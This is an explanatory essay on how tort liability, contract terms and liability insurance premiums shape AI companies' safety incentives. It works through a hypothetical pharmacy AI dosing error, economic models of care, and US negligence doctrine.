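# Negligence Liability and Insurance Pricing as Incentives for AI Safety

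## How a lawsuit or a premium could change an AI company's conduct

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm done to someone else. With liability insurance, an insurer makes that payment for its policyholder in return for a regular fee, the premium. Both can give a company a reason to prevent accidents, which may cost it money in damages or higher premiums. Companies that build or sell artificial intelligence (AI) face these pressures much as makers of cars or drugs do. In the United States, the liability rules come mostly from tort law, the law of wrongful injuries, which state judges have developed case by case. Tort law bears on AI safety through its aim of deterring harmful conduct, which the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) lists as one of tort law's three purposes, alongside compensating the injured and punishing harmful conduct.

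The incentive to make a product safer after an injury, though, passes through a lawsuit, a settlement, several contracts and at least one insurance policy, and it can weaken at each step.

### The wrong dose

A pharmacy uses an AI assistant that reads prescriptions and suggests what to dispense. A lung-transplant patient brings in a prescription for tacrolimus, a drug that keeps the body from rejecting a new organ. The prescription is for five 0.5 mg capsules every twelve hours, but the assistant suggests 5 mg capsules. The pharmacist accepts the suggestion, and the patient takes 50 mg a day, ten times the prescribed dose, for about two months until worsening kidney problems help reveal the mistake. The patient sues.

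The AI assistant in this example is fictional, but the rest of the case is real. CNA and HPSO's *Pharmacist Professional Liability Exposure Claim Report*, which draws on the files of an American insurer of about 80,000 pharmacists, describes the same overdose, caused by a human pharmacist's error. The patient first demanded more than the pharmacist's policy would cover. Defense experts questioned whether the overdose or an older kidney condition had caused the harm, and the two sides settled for well below the first demand. The insurer paid about $500,000, including legal expenses.

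Most wrong-dose errors cost less. Among 187 claims that this insurer closed with a payment between 2017 and 2022, those over a wrong dose or strength cost it $72,972 on average. But HPSO's *Pharmacist Case Study* reports a $510,000 payment for a wrong-strength error after which the patient had seizures. *Medication-related Malpractice Cases*, by the malpractice insurer CRICO, reports that 41% of 3,067 cases ended in a payment, with an average of $453,000, though those cases include doctors and nurses as well as pharmacists. A company that sells dosing software therefore cannot assume that every dosing error will cost the same amount.

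The AI version of the overdose involves three businesses. The pharmacy is the deployer, the business that uses an AI system in its own operations. A vendor sold it the AI assistant, and a developer made the general-purpose model the assistant runs on. Sometimes the vendor and developer are the same company. The pharmacist might have prevented the injury by checking the label against the prescription, the vendor by testing the assistant on drugs that come in strengths differing by a factor of ten, and the developer by making the model less prone to misread a decimal point.

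Utah has a similar arrangement. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows a health company's AI to renew existing prescriptions for the state's residents. According to the office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, about three months into the trial a licensed practitioner still had to authorize every renewal, and the office had received no report of a serious safety incident.

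### Suing the right company

The patient has to identify the company at fault and prove a claim against it, usually negligence. Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care that injures someone to whom the defendant owed a duty of care. A court compares what the defendant did with the standard of care, which is the precautions a reasonable party would have taken in the same position. According to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), a company owes this duty to everyone whom its activities foreseeably put at risk, even without a contract, so a patient who has never heard of the vendor or the developer can still sue them. Courts also treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of carelessness, which gives a vendor a reason to keep up with its competitors' precautions.

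Under strict liability, the patient need not prove carelessness. In a product case, the patient generally has to show that the seller sold a defective product and that the defect caused the injury, so a vendor that had tested its assistant diligently could still owe damages. Lawyers dispute whether AI software counts as a product for this purpose.

None of this affects the vendor if the patient never learns that software suggested the dose. Only the pharmacy's name is on the bottle, so the patient may sue the pharmacy alone and collect in full without the vendor hearing of the case. Causation is also hard to prove. The tacrolimus patient already had poor kidney function, and with an AI system involved, the patient must also connect the developer's choices to the model's output and that output to what the pharmacist did. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that negligence law may even lead a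 developer to avoid investigating or documenting a risk, for fear that the record will later help a plaintiff.

### Putting a sum on the harm

If the patient wins, the court awards damages. Compensatory damages cover losses such as hospital bills and missed wages, and the patient may also recover noneconomic damages for pain and suffering. For egregious behavior, a court can add punitive damages, though statutes and constitutional rules may limit the total. Most viable claims settle before a court awards damages, with the defendant paying an agreed sum and the patient dropping the claim.

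The vendor will take enough care only if these payments add up to an amount close to the harm. Suppose the assistant's flaw causes ten patients $500,000 of harm each, and two of them recover that sum. The companies responsible then pay $1 million for $5 million of harm. A $2 million repair that would have prevented all ten injuries would have cost them more than the $1 million it saved them.

Settlement also usually leaves no ruling on what the vendor should have done, so other vendors learn little about the precautions a court would expect. Cases that do reach final judgment often take several years from filing, and sometimes decades, according to Van der Merwe and colleagues. AI companies replace their models within months, so by the time a court rules, nobody may be selling the model that misread the prescription. But a long lawsuit is itself unpleasant and expensive, and companies will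 pay to avoid one. Even the pharmacist claims that ended without any payment to a patient cost the insurer $11,336 each on average, CNA and HPSO report.

### Contracts that move the loss

The pharmacy accepted the vendor's terms before it switched the assistant on, and those terms help decide who bears the loss. A liability cap limits what one party can recover from the other. An indemnity is a promise to cover the other party's losses from a stated kind of claim, and a warranty is a promise about how the product will perform.

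CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a think-tank study, quotes OpenAI's standard business terms, which cap the company's total liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. Suppose the pharmacy pays its vendor $12,000 a year on similar terms. If the patient sues only the pharmacy and settles for $500,000, the pharmacy can recover at most $12,000 under the contract, or 2.4% of the loss. The patient signed nothing with the vendor and can avoid the cap by suing it directly, so the vendor's exposure depends heavily on whom the patient sues.

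Caps like this are common in software. Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* reports that 88% of AI vendors in a sample from TermScout, a company that rates technology contracts, capped their own liability, against 81% of online software vendors generally. Warranties differ more, with only 17% of the AI contracts promising that the product would match its documentation, compared with 42% of the software contracts. The large developers indemnify their customers against intellectual-property claims, but CSIS notes that this promise does not extend to bodily injury. The pharmacy would therefore get almost no help if the assistant caused a poisoning.

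The National Law Review advises customers to seek an indemnity for inaccurate outputs and, if the vendor refuses, to bargain for human review instead. Morgan Lewis' *AI Deliverables and Liability* (2026) proposes dividing losses by control, so that the vendor pays for flaws in what it delivered and tested, while the customer pays for losses caused by using the system in an untested setting or changing it without checking it again. This is better for safety than a flat cap because whoever could have prevented the error bears the loss. But customers need bargaining power to get such terms, and CSIS reports that even large customers accept poor ones because so few companies offer the most capable models.

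A company that pays for its vendor's mistakes can still protect itself. The pharmacy can add a manual check or switch to a safer assistant, and if enough pharmacies switch, the vendor loses sales. That pressure depends on pharmacies being able to tell which assistant is safer.

In Utah, Doctronic must hold the state offices harmless from claims that arise out of the trial, and a harmed patient keeps every legal remedy against the company. Such a promise protects the state only to the extent that the company can pay. Honigman's *AI Insurance Gap*, a law firm's note to companies that buy technology, questions what a vendor's indemnity is worth without adequate insurance.

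### What the insurer pays

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites an estimate that liability insurers make about 90% of all payments to tort victims. A lawsuit, then, affects most companies mainly through their insurance.

Suppose the patient sues both the pharmacy and the vendor, and the case settles for $500,000, of which the vendor owes $300,000. The vendor's insurance policy has a $50,000 deductible, which is the part of each loss the vendor must pay itself, and a $1 million limit, which is the most the insurer will pay on a claim. The vendor therefore pays $50,000 and the insurer pays $250,000. If a court had instead ordered the vendor to pay $3 million, the insurer would have paid only $1 million and the vendor would have owed the rest. If the vendor had only $400,000 in assets, the patient would never have received most of that remainder. Lawyers call such a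 company judgment-proof, and it has little reason to avoid causing harm beyond what it can pay for.

Which policy responds depends on the kind of loss:

| Policy | What it usually covers | In the pharmacy case |
|---|---|---|
| Professional liability (malpractice) | Errors by pharmacists, doctors and other professionals | The pharmacist's share of the settlement |
| General liability | Bodily injury and damage to physical property | The vendor's share, if no exclusion applies |
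| Technology errors and omissions | Customers' financial losses from a faulty technology product or service | The pharmacy's own claim for lost business; such policies often exclude bodily injury |
| Cyber | Data breaches, hacking and the resulting outages | Nothing, unless an attacker altered or stole the prescriptions |
| Directors' and officers' | Claims against a company's leaders over how they ran it | A shareholder suit alleging that executives hid the dosing problem |

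An exclusion is a clause that removes a type of loss from a policy. Many older policies neither mention nor exclude AI, and insurers call this protection silent cover. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI expressly, while a few sell affirmative cover that names it. Doctronic has a malpractice policy for the AI itself. Fortune (2026) reports that the company presents this as ensuring that the AI meets the same legal standards as a doctor. The policy can pay claims, but courts and legislatures decide which legal standards apply to the AI.

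Insurers also buy insurance, called reinsurance, against large or numerous claims. Reinsurance works when losses are mostly unrelated, so that one policyholder's bad year coincides with another's good one. But a flaw in a widely used AI model could injure patients at thousands of pharmacies in the same month. Insurers call this accumulation risk, and it is one reason they limit how much AI cover they sell. According to a *Financial Times* report cited by CSIS, OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports from the company's prospectus that Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The prospectus also warns investors that a catastrophe could exceed what insurers can cover.

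### The next premium

Insurance weakens the incentive that liability creates. A vendor that pays $50,000 of a $300,000 bill has less reason to prevent the overdose than one that pays all of it. Economists call this moral hazard. Trout lists the main ways insurers can counter it: leave part of the loss with the policyholder, set each premium by the policyholder's own risk, monitor conduct, make cover conditional on safety practices, and refuse claims from policyholders who broke the terms. If these efforts prevent more harm than moral hazard adds, insurance has what Trout calls a net regulatory effect. Trout works for a company that insures AI, but still concludes that this effect will probably not reach its potential among leading AI developers unless governments intervene.

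In the pharmacy case, the insurer might offer to renew the vendor's policy for an extra $20,000 a year, or at the old price if the vendor adds a check that holds back any unusually high dose until a second person approves it. If the check costs $30,000, the vendor recovers the money in a year and a half, and the check protects patients at every pharmacy that uses the assistant. Van der Merwe and colleagues think that premiums could influence companies more reliably than the speculative risk of a lawsuit.

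But the insurer has to be able to tell a careful vendor from a careless one. CSIS argues that at present it usually cannot, because it does not see which models its policyholders run, for what purpose, or whether the safeguards they describe exist. The insurer can charge everyone the same, but then the check doesn't lower the vendor's premium, and the riskiest companies are the most eager to buy. Or it can exclude AI. An exclusion removes moral hazard, since the vendor again bears its own losses, but it also removes the insurer's reason to ask for the check, and a small vendor may be unable to pay the patient.

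An insurance premium can change a vendor's conduct only if someone there acts on it. Saving $20,000 a year on premiums may persuade a start-up, but executives at a developer with billions in revenue may never hear of it. They may also care more about releasing a model before a competitor does. Directors' and officers' insurance could influence them more directly because it covers claims against them personally, and Sellers reports that Anthropic's costs for it are rising.

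### Kinds of evidence

Evidence on how lawsuits and premiums affect an AI company's conduct is fragmentary. Researchers can use an economic model to work out how much care a company would take under stated rules and prices, but only if the company behaves as the model assumes. Legal analysts can say which precautions a court might demand, but courts may rule differently. The record of AI lawsuits shows who sues whom and what companies changed afterwards, although a company may have planned the change anyway. Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, describes a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which deployers barely appear, so the record contains little yet about businesses like the pharmacy.

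Policies and regulatory filings show what an insurer can refuse to pay for, though it may not refuse in practice. According to CSIS, AIG sought approval for an AI exclusion but said it had no current plans to use it. Underwriting questionnaires show what insurers ask about, but it takes years of claims to learn whether the answers predict losses. Statistical studies of medicine, aviation and road traffic can measure whether injuries fell when liability or insurance changed, but software companies may respond differently from doctors and drivers. Case histories of insurers show in detail how a premium or an inspection altered conduct, but the cases may have been chosen because they were striking. There are no claims for catastrophic AI losses, so estimates depend on hypothetical accidents and comparisons with nuclear power and terrorism.

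## Economic models of fault, care and insurance

Economists who model accident law ask how much a company would spend on safety if it only compared costs. Their models use the cost of a precaution, the chance of an accident with and without it, the size of the harm, and how much of that harm the company would have to pay for. They leave out most of what complicated the pharmacy's case, such as the settlement talks and the vendor's contract.

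Suppose an AI developer can install a safeguard for $2 million a year. The safeguard cuts the chance that the developer's model causes $500 million of harm to strangers from 1% a year to 0.4%. Expected harm (the chance multiplied by the harm) therefore falls from $5 million a year to $2 million. The safeguard prevents $3 million of expected harm and costs $2 million, so society gains $1 million a year if the developer installs it. Whether a developer that cares only about its own money will install it depends on the liability rule, its assets and its insurance.

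### The Hand test

American law has a version of this comparison. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose with nobody aboard, Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a party is negligent if it skips a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of the accident, P, multiplied by the loss, L.

Few safeguards remove a risk completely, so P has to be the amount by which the safeguard lowers the probability of harm. Here that is 0.6 percentage points, and 0.6% of $500 million is $3 million. This exceeds the $2 million burden, so a developer without the safeguard would be negligent. A court that mistakenly used the full 1% would get $5 million, and could find a developer negligent for skipping a $4 million safeguard that reduced expected harm by only $3 million.

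Trout writes that, in practice, courts mostly compare a company's conduct with the best practices of its industry. If no other developer has installed the safeguard, a court may decide that reasonable care does not require it. The developer can then skip the safeguard, save $2 million a year, and owe nothing after an accident. Economists' favorable results for negligence assume that courts would apply Hand's test even to a precaution nobody in the industry takes.

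### Care under strict liability and negligence

Steven Shavell, a Harvard economist, developed much of the theory of how liability rules affect care. In the basic model in his *Liability for Accidents* (2005), strict liability and negligence lead a company to take the same precautions.

Under strict liability, the developer pays for every accident it causes. With the safeguard, it expects to pay $4 million a year, of which $2 million is for the safeguard and $2 million is for damages. Without the safeguard, it expects to pay $5 million a year in damages. It therefore installs the safeguard and saves $1 million a year, the same amount society saves. Under negligence, a developer with the safeguard pays only the $2 million for the safeguard, because a careful company owes no damages even when an accident happens. Without the safeguard, it still expects to pay $5 million, so it again installs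 the safeguard, this time saving $3 million. Victims bear the remaining $2 million of expected harm.

The larger saving makes negligence the stronger incentive, but also makes the developer more responsive to a court's mistakes. Suppose a court wrongly demanded a safeguard that had the same effect but cost $4 million. The developer would buy it under negligence, since $4 million is less than $5 million, but not under strict liability, where the safeguard and the remaining damages would cost $6 million in total.

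Courts also need to know more under negligence. Shavell points out that a court only has to observe the harm under strict liability, but under negligence it must also determine how much care was optimal and how much the company took. For an AI model, that could mean estimating how much a safeguard reduces the chance of an accident that has never happened. Strict liability leaves that estimate to the developer, which probably knows more than the court.

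Both results assume that the developer knows the odds, has $500 million, and actually pays whenever it is liable. The last assumption is doubtful because claims can easily fail. If victims collected only half the time, a developer under strict liability would expect to pay $3 million with the safeguard and $2.5 million without it, so it would skip the safeguard. Under negligence, it would expect to pay $2 million with the safeguard and $2.5 million without it, so it would still install it. The incentive disappears under strict liability once victims collect less than two-thirds of the time, and under negligence once they collect less than 40% of the time. But victims have more to prove under negligence, so they would probably collect less often.

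### How widely to deploy

A careful company can still do a lot of harm if it takes risks often enough. Suppose each new market the developer enters needs its own $2 million safeguard and adds $2 million of expected harm that the safeguard cannot prevent. Before these costs, the first market would earn $10 million a year, the second $6 million and the third $3 million. Under strict liability, the developer counts both costs, or $4 million per market, and stops at two markets. Under negligence, it counts only the cost of the safeguard, because it owes nothing for harm that happens despite due care. It therefore enters the third market as well, even though that market earns $3 million and costs society $4 million.

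Shavell first drew this distinction between care and the amount of activity in *Strict Liability Versus Negligence* (1980). A court could in principle ask whether the developer should have entered the third market at all, but it would then need to know what that market was worth, and negligence law mostly avoids such inquiries. The same problem arises with any precaution a court cannot see. Feldman's *Equilibria under negligence liability* describes the usual distinction as one between care, the observable part of precaution, and activity, the unobservable part. For an AI developer, the unobservable part could include how seriously its engineers took an odd test result.

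When victims can also affect the risk, strict liability, unlike negligence, can give them too little reason to limit their own activity. For example, someone who loses money by following an AI's advice might have relied on it less often if nobody would compensate the loss. In Shavell's model, no liability rule based only on care leads both sides to choose the right level of activity, so the better rule depends on whose activity matters more. When the harm falls on strangers, the developer's activity usually matters more.

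American courts generally reserve strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon, a restriction that Shavell (2018) criticizes in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*. Because AI is in everyday use, this restriction would tend to leave it under negligence, which creates no incentive to limit how much it is used.

When one company designs an AI tool and someone else decides when to use it, raising the user's liability can first reduce use and then increase it. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) models a physician who earns money by using an AI tool that may be less accurate for one group of patients. When liability is low, the physician uses the tool too often on that group because the payment outweighs the risk of a lawsuit. When liability is intermediate, the physician uses it too little. The vendor supplies a tool that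 is equally accurate for both groups only when liability is high, and the physician then overuses it again. A modest increase in a deployer's liability could therefore reduce the use of an AI tool without leading anyone to improve it.

### A company with too little to lose

If the developer has only $100 million in assets, an accident costs it $100 million whether the harm is $500 million or $5 billion. Without the safeguard, it expects to lose 1% of that, or $1 million a year. The safeguard costs $2 million a year, so the developer declines it under either rule. Victims then face the full 1% chance of an accident each year, and if one happens they recover at most a fifth of their losses.

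Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, shows how a company's care depends on its wealth. In the example, the developer installs the safeguard under negligence once its assets exceed $200 million, because a 1% chance of losing that sum equals the safeguard's $2 million price. Under strict liability it needs more than $333 million, because it would still owe damages for accidents that happen despite the safeguard. A developer with $250 million would therefore install the safeguard under negligence but not under strict liability. In Shavell's model, companies more realistically choose how much to spend on care, but the pattern is similar. Their care rises gradually with their assets under strict liability, whereas under negligence it jumps to the efficient level while they are still too poor to pay for the whole harm.

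A lack of assets also distorts the decision to operate at all. If the $100 million developer earned $3 million a year from its model, it would keep the model running because it would expect to lose only $1 million a year to accidents. Everyone else would bear another $4 million a year of expected harm.

This calculation probably exaggerates the problem for a company with good prospects. Trout describes a model by the economists Evans and Gilpatric in which the owners of a bankrupt company also lose its future profits. If those profits were worth $300 million to the developer's owners, an accident would cost them $400 million, and they would install the safeguard under either rule. But a start-up may be much more likely to run out of money than to cause a disaster. Spending on safety then raises its risk of bankruptcy, and in the model such a company takes even less care than its low assets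 alone would lead one to expect.

### What insurance changes

Suppose the $100 million developer is insured for the full $500 million under strict liability, at a premium equal to its expected claims. If the insurer can see whether the safeguard is in place, it charges $2 million with it and $5 million without it. Including the cost of the safeguard, the developer pays $4 million with it and $5 million without it, so it makes the same choice as a developer that could pay for the harm itself.

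If the insurer cannot see whether the developer has installed the safeguard, it has to charge the same premium either way. It knows that policyholders have no reason to install it, so it charges $5 million. Installing the safeguard would raise the developer's costs to $7 million and save it nothing. Shavell proves more generally that, when full cover is compulsory, companies take efficient care if insurers can observe it and no care if they cannot.

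A flat premium can even lead a careful company to take less care. Under strict liability, an uninsured developer with $400 million would install the safeguard, because its expected costs would be $3.6 million a year with the safeguard and $4 million without it. Full cover at a flat premium removes this incentive, so the developer would skip the safeguard and the yearly chance of an accident would rise from 0.4% to 1%. The flat premium would still discourage activity that is not worth its risk. The developer that earned $3 million a year from its model would shut it down rather than pay $5 million for insurance.

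The $100 million developer would not buy full cover voluntarily, because it expects to lose only $1 million a year uninsured and would pay $4 million with full cover and the safeguard. Of a $5 million premium, $4 million would cover harm beyond its assets, which it would not have to pay for if uninsured. A smaller policy would not help it after a $500 million accident. If it had a $300 million policy, for example, the victims would take the full payout and then the developer's own $100 million. Only cover above $400 million would protect any of its assets.

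In Shavell's model, a company that is indifferent to risk never buys cover for harm larger than its assets, and one that dislikes risk buys it only if its assets exceed a certain level. Under a negligence rule, no company in the model buys liability insurance, because taking due care removes all liability. Real companies do buy it, partly because, as Shavell acknowledges, they cannot be sure what a court will consider careful. They also face many claims smaller than $500 million, which they could have to pay from their own assets if uninsured.

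Each result in the example depends on an assumption that could easily be wrong:

| The developer's position | Yearly cost with the safeguard | Yearly cost without it | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can pay $500m, strict liability | $4m | $5m | Victims collect at least two-thirds of the time |
| Can pay $500m, negligence | $2m | $5m | Courts apply the Hand test and get it right |
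| Has $100m, strict liability | $2.4m | $1m | Owners lose only the company's current assets |
| Has $100m, negligence | $2m | $1m | Owners lose only the company's current assets |
| Has $100m, full cover at a risk-based premium | $4m | $5m | The insurer can verify the safeguard |
| Has $100m, full cover at a flat premium | $7m | $5m | The insurer has no other way to require the safeguard |

A government could make liability insurance compulsory, though Shavell (2005) again finds, in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, that this tends to weaken incentives to take care when insurers cannot observe it. A government could also let only wealthy companies operate, but that would exclude some that are worth having. For example, a rule requiring $500 million in assets would close down a developer with $100 million in assets, even if it earned $10 million a year and its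 safeguard and remaining expected harm cost $4 million.

### Where insurance could improve on liability

A developer that knows the odds of causing harm and can pay for that harm installs the safeguard without insurance. An insurer can at best preserve that result. Trout therefore argues that insurance can have a net regulatory effect, reducing harm by more than moral hazard increases it, only where something else has already weakened a company's incentives. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurer, which did not fund the research.

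Thin assets are one such weakness, and overconfidence is another. Suppose executives at a developer with plenty of money believe the chance of a $500 million accident is 0.1% a year when it is really 1%. They think they face $500,000 of expected harm a year and see no point in a $2 million safeguard. An insurer that knew the true odds would offer them premiums of $5 million without the safeguard and $2 million with it. If they bought insurance, the $3 million saving would give them a reason to adopt the safeguard even if they still underestimated the risk. But they would think both premiums were far too high. Trout expects overconfident companies to buy too little cover, and so favors making it compulsory for some risks.

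An expected bailout has much the same effect as limited assets. If the executives think the government would pay $300 million of a $500 million loss, they have only $200 million at stake, and under strict liability the safeguard is no longer worth its price to them. A risk-based premium for coverage of the full $500 million would make the safeguard worthwhile again.

Competitive pressure is harder to correct. Suppose the safeguard delays a new model and costs the developer $10 million in profits, most of which go to a rival. Society loses little, since customers still get a similar product, but the developer loses far more than the $3 million it would save on its premium. Trout concedes that accurate premiums alone would not change such a race. The insurer would have to refuse to cover developers that lack the safeguard, or do something that helps every developer, such as paying for safety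 research or lobbying for stricter rules. Developers tend to do too little safety research because they pay the whole cost up front and rivals can copy the results.

Trout expects less from insurance when a company's likely victims are its own customers, because customers, unlike third parties, can already put pressure on the company by taking their business elsewhere.

### When moral hazard wins

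Inspecting a developer or testing its safeguards costs an insurer money. An insurer will usually spend more on these checks for one $500 million policy than for five hundred $1 million policies, because each policyholder takes work to assess. Insurance insiders told Trout that policies above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of attention. A small deployer, such as the pharmacy, is likely to get a standard policy and little advice.

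Insurers also do worse when claims arrive years after the conduct that caused them. By then the careless company may have closed, so the insurer cannot raise its premium. If the technology changes quickly, old claims are little help in predicting which precautions will work next. Insurers often prefer to sell small policies for a new kind of risk and wait for claims, without studying the risk much beforehand. They cannot safely do this with catastrophes, so they tend to refuse coverage unless a government intervenes. Trout proposes such intervention for the largest AI developers.

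The most harmful possibility is that insurers find it cheaper to defeat claims than to prevent accidents. A liability insurer saves the same amount whether its policyholder avoids an injury or hides the evidence of one. Trout therefore prefers clear, strict liability, which leaves less room for legal maneuvering. A negligence rule can also discourage an insurer from improving on common practice. If one insurer covers every developer and courts follow industry custom, the insurer pays nothing for the lack of a safeguard that no developer has installed. Once some developers install it, the others may look negligent. The insurer therefore has more reason to bring the worst developers up to the usual standard than to raise that standard.

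Trout finds better prospects in mutual insurers, which their policyholders own. Policyholders keep the savings when accidents fall and have reasons to monitor one another. Specialized insurers can also hire people who understand the technology. But Trout does not estimate the size of any of these effects, and many of them counteract one another. The framework can help identify where insurance might reduce harm, but it provides no way to calculate whether insurance will do so.

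### The dispute over insurers as regulators

Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012), in *Outsourcing Regulation*, argue that insurers can sometimes regulate safety better than governments because they have better information and compete for customers. An insurer that discovers a cheap precaution can require it, offer a lower premium and win business. In the example, the insurer could offer the insured developer a $2.5 million premium if the developer installs the safeguard. The developer's total cost would fall from $5 million to $4.5 million, and the insurer would expect a profit of $500,000.

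An insurer can also let the policyholder decide whether to install a safeguard. In the Cato Institute's condensed version of the article, Ben-Shahar and Logue compare risk-based premiums to a tax on danger. Suppose a second developer has an older system in which the same safeguard would cost $4 million. If the insurer offered each developer a $3 million discount for installing it, the first would install it and the second would not. A regulator that required both to install it would waste $1 million a year at the second.

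Ben-Shahar and Logue also suggest that an insurer can deal with hidden conduct by accepting what applicants say about their precautions, investigating only those who later make a claim, and refusing to pay the ones who lied. This is much cheaper than checking everyone, but it works badly on a company with little to lose. Suppose the $100 million developer has to buy full cover and falsely reports that it has the safeguard. It pays a $2 million premium and runs a 1% chance of losing its $100 million when the insurer discovers the lie. Its expected cost is therefore $3 million, compared with $4 million if it installs the safeguard. Unless the law punishes the lie itself, the insurer has to check beforehand.

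The insurance-law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argue that insurers often lack the information or the motive to make policyholders safer than they would be without insurance, and that most of what looks like regulation by insurers only limits the moral hazard that insurance creates. Trout notes that they regard a deductible as simply the absence of insurance for part of the loss. A developer that bears the first $50 million of a loss has no more reason to prevent that part than an uninsured developer has.

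Ben-Shahar and Logue count competition in insurers' favor, but it can also weaken insurers' motive to prevent accidents. Suppose an insurer spends $1 million on research showing that a safeguard works, and persuades a developer to install it. A rival that spent nothing on research can offer the developer a lower premium. If insurers expect this, each may wait for another to do the research. Abraham and Schwarcz accept that specialized insurers can be effective, but Avraham and Porat (2023) are more pessimistic. They argue in *The Dark Side of Insurance* that insurers may preserve some risks because nobody would buy insurance if those risks disappeared. Trout reports that other scholars dispute this.

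The two sides disagree partly because they compare insurers with different things. Ben-Shahar and Logue concede that insurers' interests sometimes differ from society's, but they compare insurers with government regulators, who also lack information and may lack motivation. Abraham and Schwarcz ask whether an insured company is safer than it would be without insurance. An insurer could do better than a poorly informed regulator and still leave its policyholders less careful than if they were uninsured.

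## Legal analysis: what reasonable care would require of an AI company

The economic models treat due care as known, for example as a $2 million safeguard, but a court has to determine it from evidence, often years after the injury. Someone who sues for negligence must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused their injury. They must also show that the breach and the injury are connected closely enough for the law to impose liability, and that the law compensates that kind of loss.

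Suppose the tacrolimus patient sues the vendor of the pharmacy's AI assistant. The vendor's records show that its own tests had detected the assistant confusing capsule strengths that differ by a factor of ten. An engineer had proposed the $30,000 check from the earlier example, which requires a second person to approve any unusually high dose, but the vendor rejected it.

### Duty and breach

Duty should be easy to establish, because the vendor foreseeably put patients at risk. The vendor could still ask the judge to rule that it owed no duty. Some courts have ruled this way for car dealers who did not check whether their customers had driving licenses, according to Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a law review article on AI and negligence. In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, Choi (2024) thinks some courts might accept this argument from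 a company whose free AI service injures a distant stranger. The argument would probably fail for a company that sells dosing software to pharmacies.

The developer of the underlying model has a better argument against liability. Courts have declined to hold makers of sound component parts liable when someone else built those parts into a defective product, partly because no manufacturer could insure against every possible use. The developer can argue that this reason applies even more strongly to a general-purpose model, which has far more possible uses than a part such as a valve.

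The patient's best evidence of breach is the test result and the rejected proposal. If an overdose costs $500,000, the check is worth its price as long as it lowers the chance of one such injury by more than six percentage points. A jury might even find that rejecting the proposal showed reckless indifference and add punitive damages.

The vendor would reply that the pharmacist was already there to catch mistakes, and that staff who see too many held prescriptions start approving them without looking. It might also show that its assistant makes fewer errors than pharmacists do. But a good overall record is a weak excuse for leaving a known error in place when the repair is cheap. The court also doesn't have to understand how the model works. Ramakrishnan points out that courts in car cases look at the manufacturer's policies, its decision to release the car and the fatality rate, and that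 they judge human mistakes without expert evidence about the brain.

### Cause and shared blame

The patient must show that the vendor's carelessness, and not merely its software, caused the overdose. The check would have held back a tenfold dose. The vendor would answer that a second pharmacist might have missed the error, as the first did, and that the patient's kidneys were already in poor condition.

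Courts often ease this burden. Many presume that the victim would have heeded a warning if the company had given one. *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998) concerned a woman who became fatally ill after a Navy hospital prescribed twice the maximum dose of a drug. Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident then happens, a court can find that the negligence caused it. Ramakrishnan expects something similar in AI cases, because the same jury usually decides both carelessness and cause. Evidence of the rejected check would therefore help the patient prove both.

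A defendant can also escape liability if the link between its conduct and the injury is too remote, for example because someone else's unforeseeable act intervened. The vendor would argue that the pharmacist, a licensed professional, should have read the label. The patient would answer that the vendor sells the assistant for pharmacists to rely on. Choi treats a similar case, a doctor who errs while relying on an AI diagnostic tool, as uncertain. A jury could well blame both the pharmacy and the vendor. In some states the vendor would then pay only its own share, $300,000 in the earlier example. In others the patient could collect the full $500,000 from the vendor, which would have to recover the pharmacy's share from it.

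The developer is one step further from the harm than the vendor, and it is less likely to be liable if the vendor retrained the model. Ramakrishnan imagines a university that carelessly retrains a developer's model to diagnose rare diseases. The university may owe damages to a misdiagnosed patient, but he doubts that any court would hold the developer liable unless the developer had reason to expect the carelessness. A company is much less likely to escape liability by blaming the model itself. Choi argues that a developer that releases a volatile system without proper controls remains responsible for it, even if the developer could not predict the specific harm. California's AB 316 now prevents defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a defense.

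Deliberate misuse is harder to predict. Suppose a criminal tricks the assistant into approving forged opioid prescriptions, and a buyer dies. Van der Merwe and colleagues report that courts increasingly ask whether the defendant could have foreseen the misuse, and that AI companies' own public warnings make it hard for them to deny that they could. But courts have disagreed about whether to shield gun manufacturers from liability for misuse they could easily foresee, so states may also disagree about AI.

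Ramakrishnan argues that a developer should not have to pay when someone who learned to code from its model later robs a cryptocurrency wallet, but he calls a complete exemption for misuse indefensible. Courts have been stricter with companies that keep something very dangerous. In 2008, Florida's Supreme Court recognized that a laboratory holding anthrax had a duty to guard against its theft and use as a weapon. If an employee stole a poorly guarded model and it was used to kill people, the developer could face the same argument.

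### Losses without a physical injury

The tacrolimus patient can claim for kidney damage and the resulting medical bills and lost wages. If the pharmacist had caught the error a day later, and the patient had lost a night's sleep but suffered no physical harm, the patient would probably recover nothing. American courts allow claims for purely emotional distress only in narrow situations, such as when someone sees a close relative killed. In one New Jersey case, a restaurant served meat to vegetarians, who could not recover for their distress.

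A similar barrier applies to purely financial losses. If the pharmacy loses customers because of the assistant's mistakes, a court will usually limit it to the remedies in its contract with the vendor, which may cap the claim at a year's fees. The barrier exists partly to prevent unlimited liability, since a single mistake can cost thousands of people money. Choi notes exceptions for professional malpractice and, increasingly, for data breaches.

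These limits matter more for AI than for most machines because AI can harm people through words alone. Ramakrishnan describes an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer because its developer was careless, and a chatbot whose sexualized messages cause a child severe distress. Under existing negligence rules, neither victim would have a claim against the developer.

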